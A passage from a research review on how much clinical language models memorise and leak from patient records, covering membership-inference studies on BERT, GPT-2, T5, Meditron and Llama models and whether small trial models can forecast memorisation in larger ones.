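The other 61% of tokens served only as context. An autoregressive model predicts every token in every epoch, so it is trained far more often to produce each diagnosis in a note. This is one reason to expect GPT-2 or GPT-3 to memorise more than a BERT model of the same size.

### Membership tests on DistilBERT, BERT and GPT-2

Jagannatha and colleagues compared masked and autoregressive models directly. They trained DistilBERT, BERT and the smallest GPT-2 on hospital notes for four epochs, using 70% of the patients and holding out the rest. Their main experiments used MIMIC-III and notes from UMass Memorial Health Care, a US hospital system.

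Besides the test based on the model's error, the team tried two that require access to the model's parameters. One measured how widely the model spread its attention over the words of a snippet. The other measured how much each layer would change if the model trained on the snippet again, since a model should have less to learn from text it has already trained on. The team trained a simple classifier on these measurements from a fifth of the snippets and tested it on the rest.

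The test based on changes to the layers worked best. GPT-2 had the highest membership advantage, at up to 7%, and DistilBERT generally had the lowest. Even at 7%, a flag is only weak evidence that a particular snippet was in the training data. Averaging the error over a whole hospital stay raised the advantage, and averaging it over all of a patient's notes raised it further.

In most models trained for more than one epoch, the advantage was higher for patients with rarer combinations of illnesses. The team found this by estimating how probable each patient's set of diagnosis codes was, grouping patients by that probability, and calculating the advantage within each group. An average advantage of a few per cent can therefore understate the risk to the patients who are easiest to recognise.

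Jagannatha and colleagues concluded that larger models leak more, at 7% against 2% for smaller ones. But the largest model they tested has less than twice as many parameters as the smallest. DistilBERT has about 66 million, BERT has 110 million and the smallest version of GPT-2 has 117 million. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as that version of GPT-2.

BERT and GPT-2 are nearly the same size, so the difference in their leakage must come mainly from something else, most likely the training task. DistilBERT and BERT are a better test of size because both are masked models. However, DistilBERT's developers trained it to imitate BERT, so its lower leakage could come from that training as well as from having fewer parameters.

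The measurement may also explain part of the difference between BERT and GPT-2. To test BERT, the team hid a random selection of words, which would usually differ from the selection hidden during training. BERT's error therefore depends partly on whether the hidden words happen to be easy to predict, which makes the test less reliable. GPT-2 predicts every token in order, so its error has no such randomness.

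### A stronger test of the same BERT models

Some passages are easy to predict even for a model that has never trained on them, which weakens any test based only on error. Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, corrected for this by using a reference model. They took the clinical BERT models that Lehman and colleagues had trained, and compared them with a BERT model trained on about 4 billion words of biomedical text but no MIMIC notes:

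score = clinical model's error − reference model's error

A low score means that the clinical model predicts the passage better than a comparable model does, which suggests that the passage was in the clinical model's training data. BERT does not directly compute a probability for a whole passage, so the team hid 15% of the tokens at random, repeated this ten times and averaged the prediction errors.

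On passages of more than 20 tokens, adding the reference model raised the AUROC for the smaller BERT from 0.662, with error alone, to 0.900. At a cut-off that falsely flagged 1% of held-out passages, the share of training passages found rose from 1.1% to 60.4%. Combining all of a patient's passages gave an AUROC of 0.992. An outsider would not need a medical reference model, since using ordinary BERT as the reference gave 0.883 for single passages.

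These results are consistent with the earlier failure to recover patients' conditions. In the membership test, the tester already has a passage from the notes and asks only whether the model trained on it. Lehman and colleagues started with a patient's name and tried to recover a diagnosis, which is much harder. BERT had evidently stored traces of individual passages, but a name was not enough to retrieve them.

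Even when a model has little capacity relative to its training data, a hospital has no guarantee that membership will stay private. BERT has only about 0.6 bits of capacity for each token of MIMIC-III, a level at which Morris and colleagues found membership inference only slightly better than guessing. Their test used error alone, and the clinical BERT scored a modest 0.662 on that kind of test. The stronger test was much better at inferring membership from the same model.

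Mireshghallah and colleagues also compared the two sizes of BERT:

| Model | AUROC, error alone | AUROC, with reference model | Training passages found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 0.662 | 0.900 | 60.4% |
| Smaller BERT, longer training | 0.656 | 0.894 | 58.6% |
| Larger BERT | 0.679 | 0.904 | 57.6% |
| Larger BERT, longer training | 0.700 | 0.905 | 56.2% |

The slightly higher AUROC of the larger models has been taken as a hint that larger models memorise more. But with the reference model, tripling the number of parameters raised the AUROC by only 0.004, and the share of passages found at the strict cut-off fell. These clinical models leaked about equally at both sizes, and because the held-out group had only 89 patients, the small differences are weak evidence in either direction.

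The model trained with a name in front of every sentence had an AUROC of 0.960, higher than any in the table. Names may make passages more distinctive and so easier to detect. However, the held-out passages had no names in front of them, so the high AUROC may partly reflect this difference in format.

The team showed that earlier tests understated leakage from masked models, and argued that earlier researchers were wrong to regard these models as more private than autoregressive ones. But they did not run the stronger test on GPT-2, whose score might also have risen, so it is still unclear which design leaks more.

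### T5 and the fill-in-the-blank measure

T5 comes in a much wider range of sizes than BERT. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues tested versions with 77 million to 11 billion parameters, all trained on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. Larger versions memorised more, as in the GPT-Neo family, so a masked training task does not remove the effect of size.

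T5 memorised much less of its training data than a GPT-Neo model of similar size. T5 with 3 billion parameters memorised 3.5% of the passages that occurred 100 times in its training data, while GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters memorised 53.6%.

The two percentages come from different tasks. GPT-Neo received the first 150 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50 exactly. T5 is not designed to continue a text, so the team hid a random 15% of the tokens in each passage and counted the passage as memorised if T5 filled every gap correctly. For a 200-token passage, T5 received 170 tokens and had to supply the other 30.

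T5's task is easier in some respects, because it has fewer tokens to supply and can use the text on both sides of each gap. But the gaps are scattered, so a model that has memorized one phrase may get little help with a gap several lines away. GPT-Neo only has to continue the text, and each correct token makes the next one easier to retrieve. T5 also gets no credit for a passage if it fills a single gap with "physician" where the original had "doctor".

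Scoring passages as all or nothing exaggerates differences in accuracy. Suppose that each model had the same chance of getting every token right, regardless of the others:

T5: 0.894³⁰ ≈ 3.5%

GPT-Neo: 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 54%

On this assumption, T5 would predict about 89% of tokens correctly and GPT-Neo about 99%. Real passages vary in difficulty, so these figures are not estimates of the models' accuracy, but they show that a much smaller gap in accuracy on individual tokens can produce a 15-fold gap in memorised passages.

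T5 also gets less training than GPT-Neo on each word of a repeated passage. If a passage occurs 100 times and the program hides a new 15% of it each time, T5 predicts any given word about 15 times, while GPT-Neo predicts it 100 times. The two models were also trained on different collections of text, which can greatly change how much they memorise.

T5's results were also irregular in that passages that occurred 138 to 158 times were more likely to count as memorised than those that occurred 159 to 196 times. Carlini and colleagues found that the less repeated group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to fill in. Hospital templates could cause the same problem.

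Tirumala and colleagues scored both masked and autoregressive models by the share of individual tokens they predicted correctly. Besides the Wikipedia experiments described earlier, they trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on a collection of about 39 billion tokens. Larger models of both kinds needed fewer training steps to reach a given accuracy. This supports the trend in T5 without relying on all-or-nothing scoring. But it is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the models were not trained on this collection repeatedly and much of their accuracy probably came from learning general patterns in English.

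### Changing only the training task

To isolate the effect of the training task, researchers need models that are otherwise the same. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* compares two such Llama models, each with 3 billion parameters. One learned to predict text from left to right. The other learned to write the middle of a passage after processing the text on both sides of it. To train it this way, the researchers cut each book excerpt into three parts and moved the middle part to the end. They did the same to half of the web pages that made up most of the training data.

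Both models trained for one epoch on about 103 billion tokens. The training data included excerpts from old books, which the researchers repeated between 1 and 128 times. They gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would write the next 32 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%.

Of roughly 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. But the fill-in-the-middle model was slightly better at reproducing parts of a passage, and it had more extractable passages at 128 repetitions. For longer continuations, it needed more repetitions to exceed the left-to-right model.

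According to the researchers, the left-to-right model is more likely to produce long exact continuations because it trains on each excerpt in the same order every time. The other model trains on a different division of the excerpt each time, so it becomes better at reconstructing pieces of the text but assigns less probability to any one long sequence. If this also applies to hospital notes, a test that requires 50 exact tokens would understate what someone could recover from a model trained the second way, since a diagnosis may be only two or three tokens long.

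Overall, the left-to-right model had about 1.5 times as many extractable passages as the fill-in-the-middle model, compared with a 15-fold difference between GPT-Neo and T5. Training with text on both sides of a gap is probably not enough to explain why T5 scored so low. The comparison is only indirect, because the fill-in-the-middle model is still autoregressive and lacks T5's separate encoder.

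Text before the gap helped more than text after it. When all 100 tokens of context came before the gap, 85.5% of the correct tokens were among the model's 40 most probable choices, compared with 77.6% when all of the context came after. Both models also recalled the beginning of an excerpt better than passages chosen at random from the rest. Many hospital notes begin with details that identify the patient, so this may be a problem for models trained on notes with names in them.

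### What can be said about GPT-3

GPT-3 has the same training task as GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and nearly the same design as GPT-2, so the evidence from those families applies to it more directly than the evidence from BERT. GPT-3 probably memorises more than a smaller model trained in the same way on the same text.

It is not known how much more training data GPT-3 leaks than GPT-2. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's parameters or its training data, so outsiders cannot feed it passages that they know it trained on and count the exact completions. The largest OPT model is the same size as GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, but Carlini and colleagues could not get access to it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, a successor to GPT-3, which shows that keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent leakage.

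The warning also covered a GPT-3 trained on patient records, but a hospital cannot continue GPT-3's pretraining on its own computers without the parameters. In practice, the concern applies to open autoregressive models that a hospital can train itself. One such model, the nine-billion-parameter model in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, revealed abortions and HIV infections when given appointment details.

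Names and record numbers may especially help autoregressive models memorise patient notes. Tirumala and colleagues put a unique number in front of each training passage for an autoregressive model with 125 million parameters, and the model memorised the passages faster. Adding the numbers to the model's vocabulary accounted for part of the speedup, and using them as labels increased it further. A patient's name at the top of a note could serve as a similar label.

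### Clinical-T5 and GatorTronGPT

Since the warning, developers have trained models of both the T5 and GPT-3 designs on hospital text. Lehman and Johnson (2023) released *Clinical-T5*, a set of four T5 models trained on the notes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Three have about 220 million parameters and one has 770 million. They trained one of the smaller models from scratch with 28 passes through the notes, so it had many chances to memorise them.

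Eric Lehman, who also led the BERT study, and Alistair Johnson restricted access to their T5 models because the models might leak training data. Researchers must complete the same kind of training and sign the same kind of agreement as they would to use the MIMIC notes. To justify the restriction, Lehman and Johnson cite the experiments on GPT-2 and argue that leakage is more likely in models with a decoder, the part that writes text. They don't report testing their models for leakage, and nobody else appears to have published such a test.

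*ClinicalT5*, by Lu, Dou and Nguyen, describes a model with almost the same name from a separate project. *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?*, by Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), compares models of this type with general T5 models on how well they perform clinical tasks, not on how much training data they leak.

GatorTronGPT is closer to GPT-3, whose design it uses. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, trained versions with 5 billion and 20 billion parameters from scratch. The training data contained 82 billion words of de-identified notes on about 2 million patients at University of Florida Health, and 195 billion words of general text from the Pile. No one appears to have published a leakage test of this model either.

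GatorTronGPT shows why the number of parameters is a poor guide to the risk. Using the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the larger version has:

20 billion × 3.6 ÷ 277 billion words ≈ 0.26 bits per word

GatorTronGPT has about 180 times as many parameters as BERT, but its storage capacity per training token is less than half of the 0.6 bits that BERT has for each token of MIMIC-III. A hospital system with enough notes can therefore train a large model without giving it the capacity to store most of them. But a low average would not protect a patient whose details staff had copied from note to note, and the results for BERT show that a strong membership test can succeed at similarly low ratios.

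A leakage test would be particularly useful for GatorTronGPT because the team had it write 20 billion words of artificial clinical notes and trained other models on them. They suggest that artificial notes could help researchers who cannot get access to real ones, partly because automatic de-identification never removes every identifier. If GatorTronGPT had memorised passages from real notes, some of those passages could reappear in the artificial ones.

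Peng and colleagues found that the artificial notes contained about eight times as many distinct words as a sample of real notes of similar length, and that two doctors could not reliably tell the artificial notes from real ones. Neither result rules out copying, because a collection can be varied overall and still contain passages from a patient's record, and a copied passage would look real to a doctor.

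The University of Florida project also produced models that would allow a better test of size than the two versions of BERT. *A large language model for electronic health records* describes GatorTron, a BERT-type model with versions of 345 million, 3.9 billion and 8.9 billion parameters, trained on more than 90 billion words of mostly clinical text. Running the stronger membership test on all three would show how leakage changes over a 26-fold range of sizes in models of the same design.

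## Whether the size effect has been shown on medical text and patient records

Nobody appears to have published a leakage test that covers a wide range of model sizes trained on the same patient records. One study compared models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on public medical text rather than patient records. The larger model reproduced about twice as much of a collection of clinical guidelines, but the difference on research papers was tiny.

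Li, Qian and colleagues made this comparison as part of a broader study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (2025), published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They tested models after continued pretraining on medical text and after fine-tuning on either exam questions or hospital records.

### Meditron with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters

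Meditron's developers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 on clinical guidelines, abstracts from the MEDLINE database, full research articles from PubMed Central and some general text.

Li and colleagues gave each model the first 50 tokens of a document and had it generate up to 500 more. They counted the document as memorised if the output contained a run of at least 30 tokens that matched the original. This criterion is easier to meet than the one used for GPT-Neo, where a model had to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. They drew 100 documents at random from each collection and repeated the draw 100 times.

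| Text | Tokens in collection | Llama 2, 7 billion, no medical training | Meditron, 7 billion | Meditron, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 117 million | 1.23% | 10.48% | 21.78% |
| MEDLINE abstracts | 5.5 billion | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.59% |
| Full articles | 40.7 billion | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.41% |
| General text | 420 million | 2.27% | 1.95% | 3.68% |

The abstracts show no clear effect of model size. In 10,000 draws, the larger model reproduced text from about 59 abstracts and the smaller one from about 50, a gap that chance could easily produce.

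The comparison also lacks a baseline, because Li and colleagues did not test the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without medical training. This matters because the larger Meditron recalled 1.9 times as much general text as the smaller one, and most of that lead probably comes from Llama 2's original training or from better guessing. The smaller Meditron recalled slightly less general text than Llama 2 did, so the continued pretraining had apparently added nothing there.

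On the guidelines, the lead is too big to explain in this way. Medical training added 10.48 − 1.23 = 9.25 points to the smaller model's score. If it added no more than that to the larger model's, the larger Llama 2 must already have scored:

21.78 − 9.25 ≈ 12.5%

That would be ten times the smaller Llama 2's score, so the larger Meditron almost certainly memorised more of the guidelines. On full articles, the same calculation gives 0.34% for the larger Llama 2, 1.9 times the smaller one's score. The ratio is the same on general text, so the medical training may not have added more to the larger model than to the smaller one.

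Repetition probably explains why the guidelines scored so much higher than the research papers. Li and colleagues examined 400 guideline passages that the smaller Meditron had reproduced and found that 192 were the same disclaimer from WikiDoc, a medical website. They did not sort the larger model's passages in this way, so its extra recall could come from medical advice or from the same disclaimer.

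Guidelines also differ from patient notes, which limits what the result implies for hospitals. Publishers want people to repeat guidelines, and Li and colleagues class accurate recall of them as beneficial. A general model may already have trained on guidelines, but it is much less likely to have trained on notes that a hospital keeps private. Notes also contain details, such as Odile Varga's bees, that occur only in one person's record. The doubling on guidelines is a reason to expect some effect of size on notes, but it does not show how large that effect would be.

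### Exam questions

Li and colleagues also compared model sizes after fine-tuning on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed one of the four answer options from each question and asked the model to write another. The table shows how often the model wrote the exact option they had removed.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion, not fine-tuned on the questions | 5.30% | 12.44% |
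| PMC-LLaMA, 7 billion | 6.50% | 11.75% |
| PMC-LLaMA, 13 billion | 7.75% | 14.22% |
| Meditron, 7 billion | 7.30% | 13.70% |
| Meditron, 70 billion | 9.90% | 17.50% |

The larger model did better in every pair, but a missing option is fairly easy to guess from the question and the other three options. OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 20 billion parameters, wrote 14.15% of the missing MedQA options before any fine-tuning on them, more than the larger Meditron wrote after fine-tuning. The questions may have been in gpt-oss's earlier training data, or it may just be good at guessing. The table has no results for the larger models before adaptation, so we can't tell memorisation from medical knowledge in their scores.

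The PMC-LLaMA results also show how much the training procedure can matter. The developers' fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter version reproduced runs of 30 tokens from 18.20% of the MedQA questions. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model themselves, the share was 3.00%, close to the 2.65% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues suspect the developers trained for too long. Anyone who compared the developers' 13-billion-parameter model with a smaller one from another team could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

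### A model trained on MIMIC notes

Li and colleagues tested one model with continued pretraining on patient notes, the 13-billion-parameter Me-LLaMA. Its developers continued Llama 2's pretraining on 129 billion tokens of research papers and MIMIC notes. Given the first 50 tokens of a MIMIC-III note, Me-LLaMA reproduced a run of 30 tokens from 15.32% of the notes, compared with 0.10% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

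Me-LLaMA is less than twice the size of that baseline, so size cannot explain a 150-fold difference, and nearly all of it must come from training on the notes. But the baseline was not trained on the notes, so it could not have learned the headings and stock phrases that one hospital uses for every patient. Only a comparison with held-out MIMIC patients would show how much of the 15.32% was specific to individual patients.

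The amount of training data gives another reason for caution. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Me-LLaMA has:

13 billion × 3.6 ÷ 129 billion ≈ 0.36 bits per token

This is less than BERT had for each token of MIMIC-III and far too little to store most of the text. Either much of the matching text was standard wording, or the model memorised passages that staff had copied from note to note. Hospital notes are likely to contain both.

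### Fine-tuning on Yale records

The study's most direct evidence about identifiable patients comes from the Yale New Haven Health System. Li and colleagues used one record from each of 13,000 people admitted through the emergency department between 2014 and 2024. They trained the models on 10,000 of these records to list a patient's diagnoses from the doctor's account of the illness and the laboratory results, and kept the rest for validation and testing. They left the identifiers in so they could count how many the models leaked.

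They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and a medical version of it, Med-Llama-3. To save computing power they used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's first diagnosis was correct for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%.

The table shows the share of training records from which each model reproduced a run of 30 tokens.

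| Tokens of the record supplied | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Med-Llama-3, before | Med-Llama-3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% | 5.18% | 25.88% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

When prompted with 500 tokens of a record, Llama 3 and Med-Llama-3 each scored 7% to 9% before training on any of these patients' records, so a model can match some text without memorising it, by repeating part of the prompt or predicting routine text. Fine-tuning raised each score by about 21 percentage points. With 50 tokens, Med-Llama-3 reproduced text from twice as many records as Llama 3. The two models are the same size, so Med-Llama-3's earlier medical training probably made the records easier to memorise.

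The team then used detection software to look for PHI in the fine-tuned Llama 3's responses to the 10,000 training records, and checked each item found against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 items: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

The PHI count can't be read as a number of exposed patients, because the definition Li and colleagues used also covers doctors and hospitals. Their example of a leaked name is a doctor's signature on a report. Finding an item in a patient's record also does not prove that the model memorised it, because a model can guess an age or copy a date from the prompt. Repeating the count on the test patients would show how many items the model can produce without having trained on the record.

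The team checked 200 of the responses that overlapped most clearly with the records for anything the software had missed, and found another 128 sensitive items. They classed 30 of these as PHI, but 23 of the 30 were the patient's sex, which is not one of HIPAA's 18 identifiers. The other 98 fell outside the usual definitions of PHI and included 32 mentions of a relative who had given the medical history, 29 laboratory findings and 19 histories of alcohol or other substance use. Removing names and dates from the training data would have left most of these in place.

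Memorisation also began well before the model finished learning the task. The team saved Med-Llama-3 after each of ten epochs and found that its recall of training text had risen substantially by the third or fourth. Its error on new patients kept falling until the seventh epoch, when its diagnoses were also most accurate. By then it reproduced text from 7.53% of the training records, and by the tenth epoch from 11.61%. Stopping at the seventh epoch would therefore avoid about a third of the final memorisation, but stopping early enough to avoid much more would make the diagnoses less accurate.

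### Why memorised text survives fine-tuning

Li and colleagues report that up to 87% of what a model memorised in continued pretraining remains after fine-tuning. The figure comes from the smaller Meditron and public guidelines. They listed the passages of 50 tokens that the model reproduced before and after fine-tuning on exam questions, then calculated:

overlap = passages on both lists ÷ passages on either list

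The overlap was 87% with 500-token prompts and between 62% and 72% with shorter ones. For MEDLINE abstracts it ranged from 50% to 76%.

Overlap is slightly different from survival, because the bottom of the fraction includes passages that appeared only after fine-tuning. With 500-token prompts, 87.16% of all the passages were on both lists and 6.65% only on the earlier one. The share that survived was therefore:

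87.16 ÷ (87.16 + 6.65) ≈ 93%

The same calculation gives 71% to 83% for guidelines with shorter prompts, and 59% to 78% for abstracts. The model reproduced another 6% of the passages only after fine-tuning on exam questions, which are unlikely to have taught it the wording of guidelines. Small changes to a model can evidently cause it to reproduce a stored passage as well as prevent it from doing so.

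The fine-tuning method probably explains the high survival rate, though the team did not test this. They used LoRA for three epochs, which left the parameters that held the guidelines unchanged, and the added parameters could only adjust the output. Training on exam questions also put little pressure on the model to stop producing guideline text. If nearly half of the memorised guideline passages were the same disclaimer, the model had probably memorised them more strongly than most text because they were repeated.

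Notes about individual patients might survive less well. But a hospital that pretrains a model on its notes shouldn't count on later fine-tuning for another task to remove them.

### The closest tests on patient records

The best comparison of sizes on actual patient notes is still between the two clinical BERT models, where Mireshghallah and colleagues found almost no difference. Jagannatha and colleagues trained three models on the same notes, but those models differed in design as well as size. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* tested only one size of notes model, and Stibbe and colleagues tested only one size of coded-event model. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that larger ones memorised more from medical cases, but the cases were published reports with invented patient identifiers.

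Two of the existing Clinical-T5 models, with 220 million and 770 million parameters, had nearly the same amount of training on clinical notes (40 billion and 38 billion tokens, according to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*). Testing both for leakage would isolate the effect of size fairly well, though only over a 3.5-fold range.

Researchers have also trained series of models on coded events to study how well they predict. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) describes how prediction error changes with model size, and finds that gains level off when models become too large for the available data. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a model trained in three sizes on 151 billion tokens. Someone with access to the models and records could test either series for leakage without training anything new.

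However, the results might not apply to a hospital that adapts a large general model. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* cites earlier research that found that models of patient events work best with far more training tokens per parameter than ordinary language models. A model trained that way has less capacity for each token.

### The missing experiment

Stibbe and colleagues call for researchers to measure how well models recall canaries across different model sizes, amounts of data and lengths of training. *The mosaic memory of large language models* describes a similar experiment on text other than patient notes. The experiment used GPT-Neo models of three sizes, trained at the same learning rate on text containing planted sequences. When a sequence occurred ten times, a membership test had an AUROC of 0.61 on the model with 125 million parameters and an almost perfect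 AUROC on the one with 2.7 billion.

A test of the size effect on patient records would need one collection of notes, such as MIMIC-IV, and one family of open models in perhaps six sizes, from 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers would put invented names into the notes, as Lehman and colleagues did, and split the patients at random. Every model would train on the same patients' notes in the same order for the same number of epochs. The researchers would also need to decide whether to use the same learning rate for every size, since that choice can change the result.

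Before training, they would add canaries, like the random reference number in Varga's note, to some of the notes and vary the number of copies. They should change a few words in some copies, because doctors often edit the text they copy.

A study of the size effect would test models of each size before and after training on the patient notes. The test before training would provide the baseline missing from the Meditron comparison, and held-out patients would provide the one missing from Me-LLaMA. For each size, the study would report the difference in leakage between training patients and held-out patients.

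The groups would have to be large. If a model reveals a diagnosis for about 15% of patients, 300 people in each group would give a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, and 5,000 in each would give about 1.4 points.

Computing power should not be a serious obstacle. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token, so three epochs over 2 billion tokens of notes would take the largest model:

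6 × 30 billion × 6 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ operations

A single processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about a month.

A second series of models, with training data increased in proportion to model size, would help show whether leakage depends more on size itself or on the ratio of capacity to data. The smallest model would train on 1/300 of the notes and the largest on all of them. Larger models should leak more in both series if size itself drives leakage, but if the ratio matters most, leakage should rise in the first series and stay roughly level in the second. The researchers should also measure what someone who knows a patient's name and appointment date could learn from each model, since larger models might copy more text without revealing many more diagnoses.

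## Whether small trial runs can forecast what a large model will memorise

A hospital that wants a large model could first train a small one on the same records, test it for leakage, and go ahead with the large one if the small one passed. Developers already forecast a large model's prediction error from small trial runs, so they might reasonably hope to forecast memorisation the same way.

A trial could be used to forecast an overall rate, such as the share of patients whose notes the large model will reproduce, or to identify the particular records that the model will memorise. The extrapolation to GPT-3 and the membership inference formula from Morris and colleagues are both forecasts of an overall rate. A hospital that wants to remove the records at risk before training needs the second kind of forecast.

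### Forecasting which passages a model will memorise

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, made the first direct test of the second kind of forecast. They used Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. The team gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 32 tokens with the original:

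score = tokens that match in the right position ÷ 32

A passage counted as memorised only if its score was 1. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, memorised 1.62% of its training passages.

The team then treated each smaller model as a forecast of the largest one and calculated two numbers:

precision = passages both models memorised ÷ passages the small model memorised

recall = passages both models memorised ÷ passages the large model memorised

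| Parameters | Precision | Recall | Passages memorised, relative to the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.956 | 0.197 | 21% |
| 160 million | 0.948 | 0.289 | 30% |
| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 | 43% |
| 1 billion | 0.931 | 0.512 | 55% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.926 | 0.554 | 60% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.909 | 0.658 | 72% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 | 90% |

The last column is recall divided by precision. Precision was high at every size, so the largest model had memorised nearly everything the smaller ones had. It had also memorised a great deal of other data.

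Biderman and colleagues care more about recall than precision because a miss is much more expensive than a false alarm. A false alarm leads a developer to discard a cheap trial model that was actually fine, while a miss leads them to pay for a large model that leaks.

A trial model with low recall does little to protect patients. Suppose, for example, that a hospital has 50,000 patients and that a large model trained on their notes would memorise a passage about each of 1,000 of them. Suppose also that the trial model has the same precision and recall as the smallest Pythia model.

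| | Large model memorises a passage | Large model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial model memorises a passage | 197 | 9 | 206 |
| Trial model does not | 803 | 48,991 | 49,794 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

The precision is 197 ÷ 206, or about 96%. If the hospital removes those 206 patients and trains the large model on the rest, the model will still memorise passages about roughly 803 people. If the trial model did not memorise anything about Odile Varga, her risk is 803 ÷ 49,794, or 1.6%, compared with 2% before the trial. For a patient the trial did flag, the risk rises from 2% to 96%. A small trial can therefore give a hospital a good reason to leave out the records it flags, but it provides almost no assurance that the others are safe to include.

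A trial with the recall of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would lower the risk for an unflagged patient to about 0.4%, but that trial model would be more than half the size of the final one.

The team got similar results with models trained on a deduplicated version of the data. When they required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, the smallest model's recall fell further, to 0.140. They tested only the start of each 2,048-token sequence, so their counts leave out anything the models memorised later in the sequence.

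Some forecasting errors may be unavoidable. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) tracked passages from one size of Pythia to the next. Over 90% of the highly memorised passages stayed highly memorised in the larger model, but a few dropped to a low memorisation score. They suggest that models memorise some passages by chance, which no trial could predict.

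### Testing the large model early

A developer can also start training the large model and test a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through. Biderman and colleagues tried this with the 12-billion-parameter model. They ran the test on only the first 23 million training sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had been trained only on those.

| Training completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
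| 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The developer would have completed most of the training by the time recall reached 0.9. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code, so some older accounts of this method may be too optimistic.

Early checkpoints of a large model are not clearly better predictors than small models for the compute they use. All the Pythia models trained on about the same number of tokens, so fully training the 1-billion-parameter model took about 8% of the compute used for the largest one. Its recall was 0.512. The largest model's first checkpoint took 16% of that compute and had a recall of 0.500. The comparison is rough because the two recall figures cover different sets of passages.

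When a trial used less than about 1% of the full run's compute, larger models trained briefly forecast memorisation better than smaller models trained for longer. Above about 10%, the smallest model that could use the whole compute budget did best. Biderman and colleagues also advise putting sensitive passages at the start of the trial's training data, so that even a short trial includes them.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured more than the model's error on a passage at each checkpoint. They also simulated a further training step, and measured whether the other training text pushed the model towards the passage or away from it and how sensitive the model's prediction was to changes in its parameters.

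The method was tested on 128 passages, half of which the finished model had memorised. After 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, the method correctly classified 90.6% of the passages for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, compared with 84.4% using prediction error alone. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%. Prediction error alone is a weaker guide in larger models because they also predict unmemorised text well.

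In real training data, far fewer than half of passages are memorised. Suppose that 1.62% of 100,000 passages are memorised, and that the method correctly classifies 90.6% of memorised passages and 90.6% of the rest. It would flag 1,468 of the 1,620 memorised passages, but also about 9,250 that were not memorised, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. A hospital might accept that, since removing every flagged passage would eliminate nine-tenths of the risky ones and lose about 11% of its text.

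But 128 passages are too few to show that the method would work this well on a whole collection. Eichin and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and consider the full calculation infeasible for an entire dataset. The method also requires the developer to have started training the large model.

The definition of memorisation, which requires all 32 tokens to match, is also a problem. An attempt to re-run the models failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages on Biderman and colleagues' list. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and software, but one changed token can turn a correct forecast into a wrong one.

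In their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the original question of predicting which particular passages a large model will memorise as "still open".

### Forecasting the overall rate

The overall rate is easier to forecast. A straight line can be fitted to the totals for the four smallest models, in the last column of the first table, against the logarithm of model size. Extended to 12 billion parameters, the line gives 87% of the number of passages that the largest model memorised. The biggest of those four models had memorised only about half of the same passages. A developer could therefore have estimated the total fairly well without knowing which passages would be memorised.

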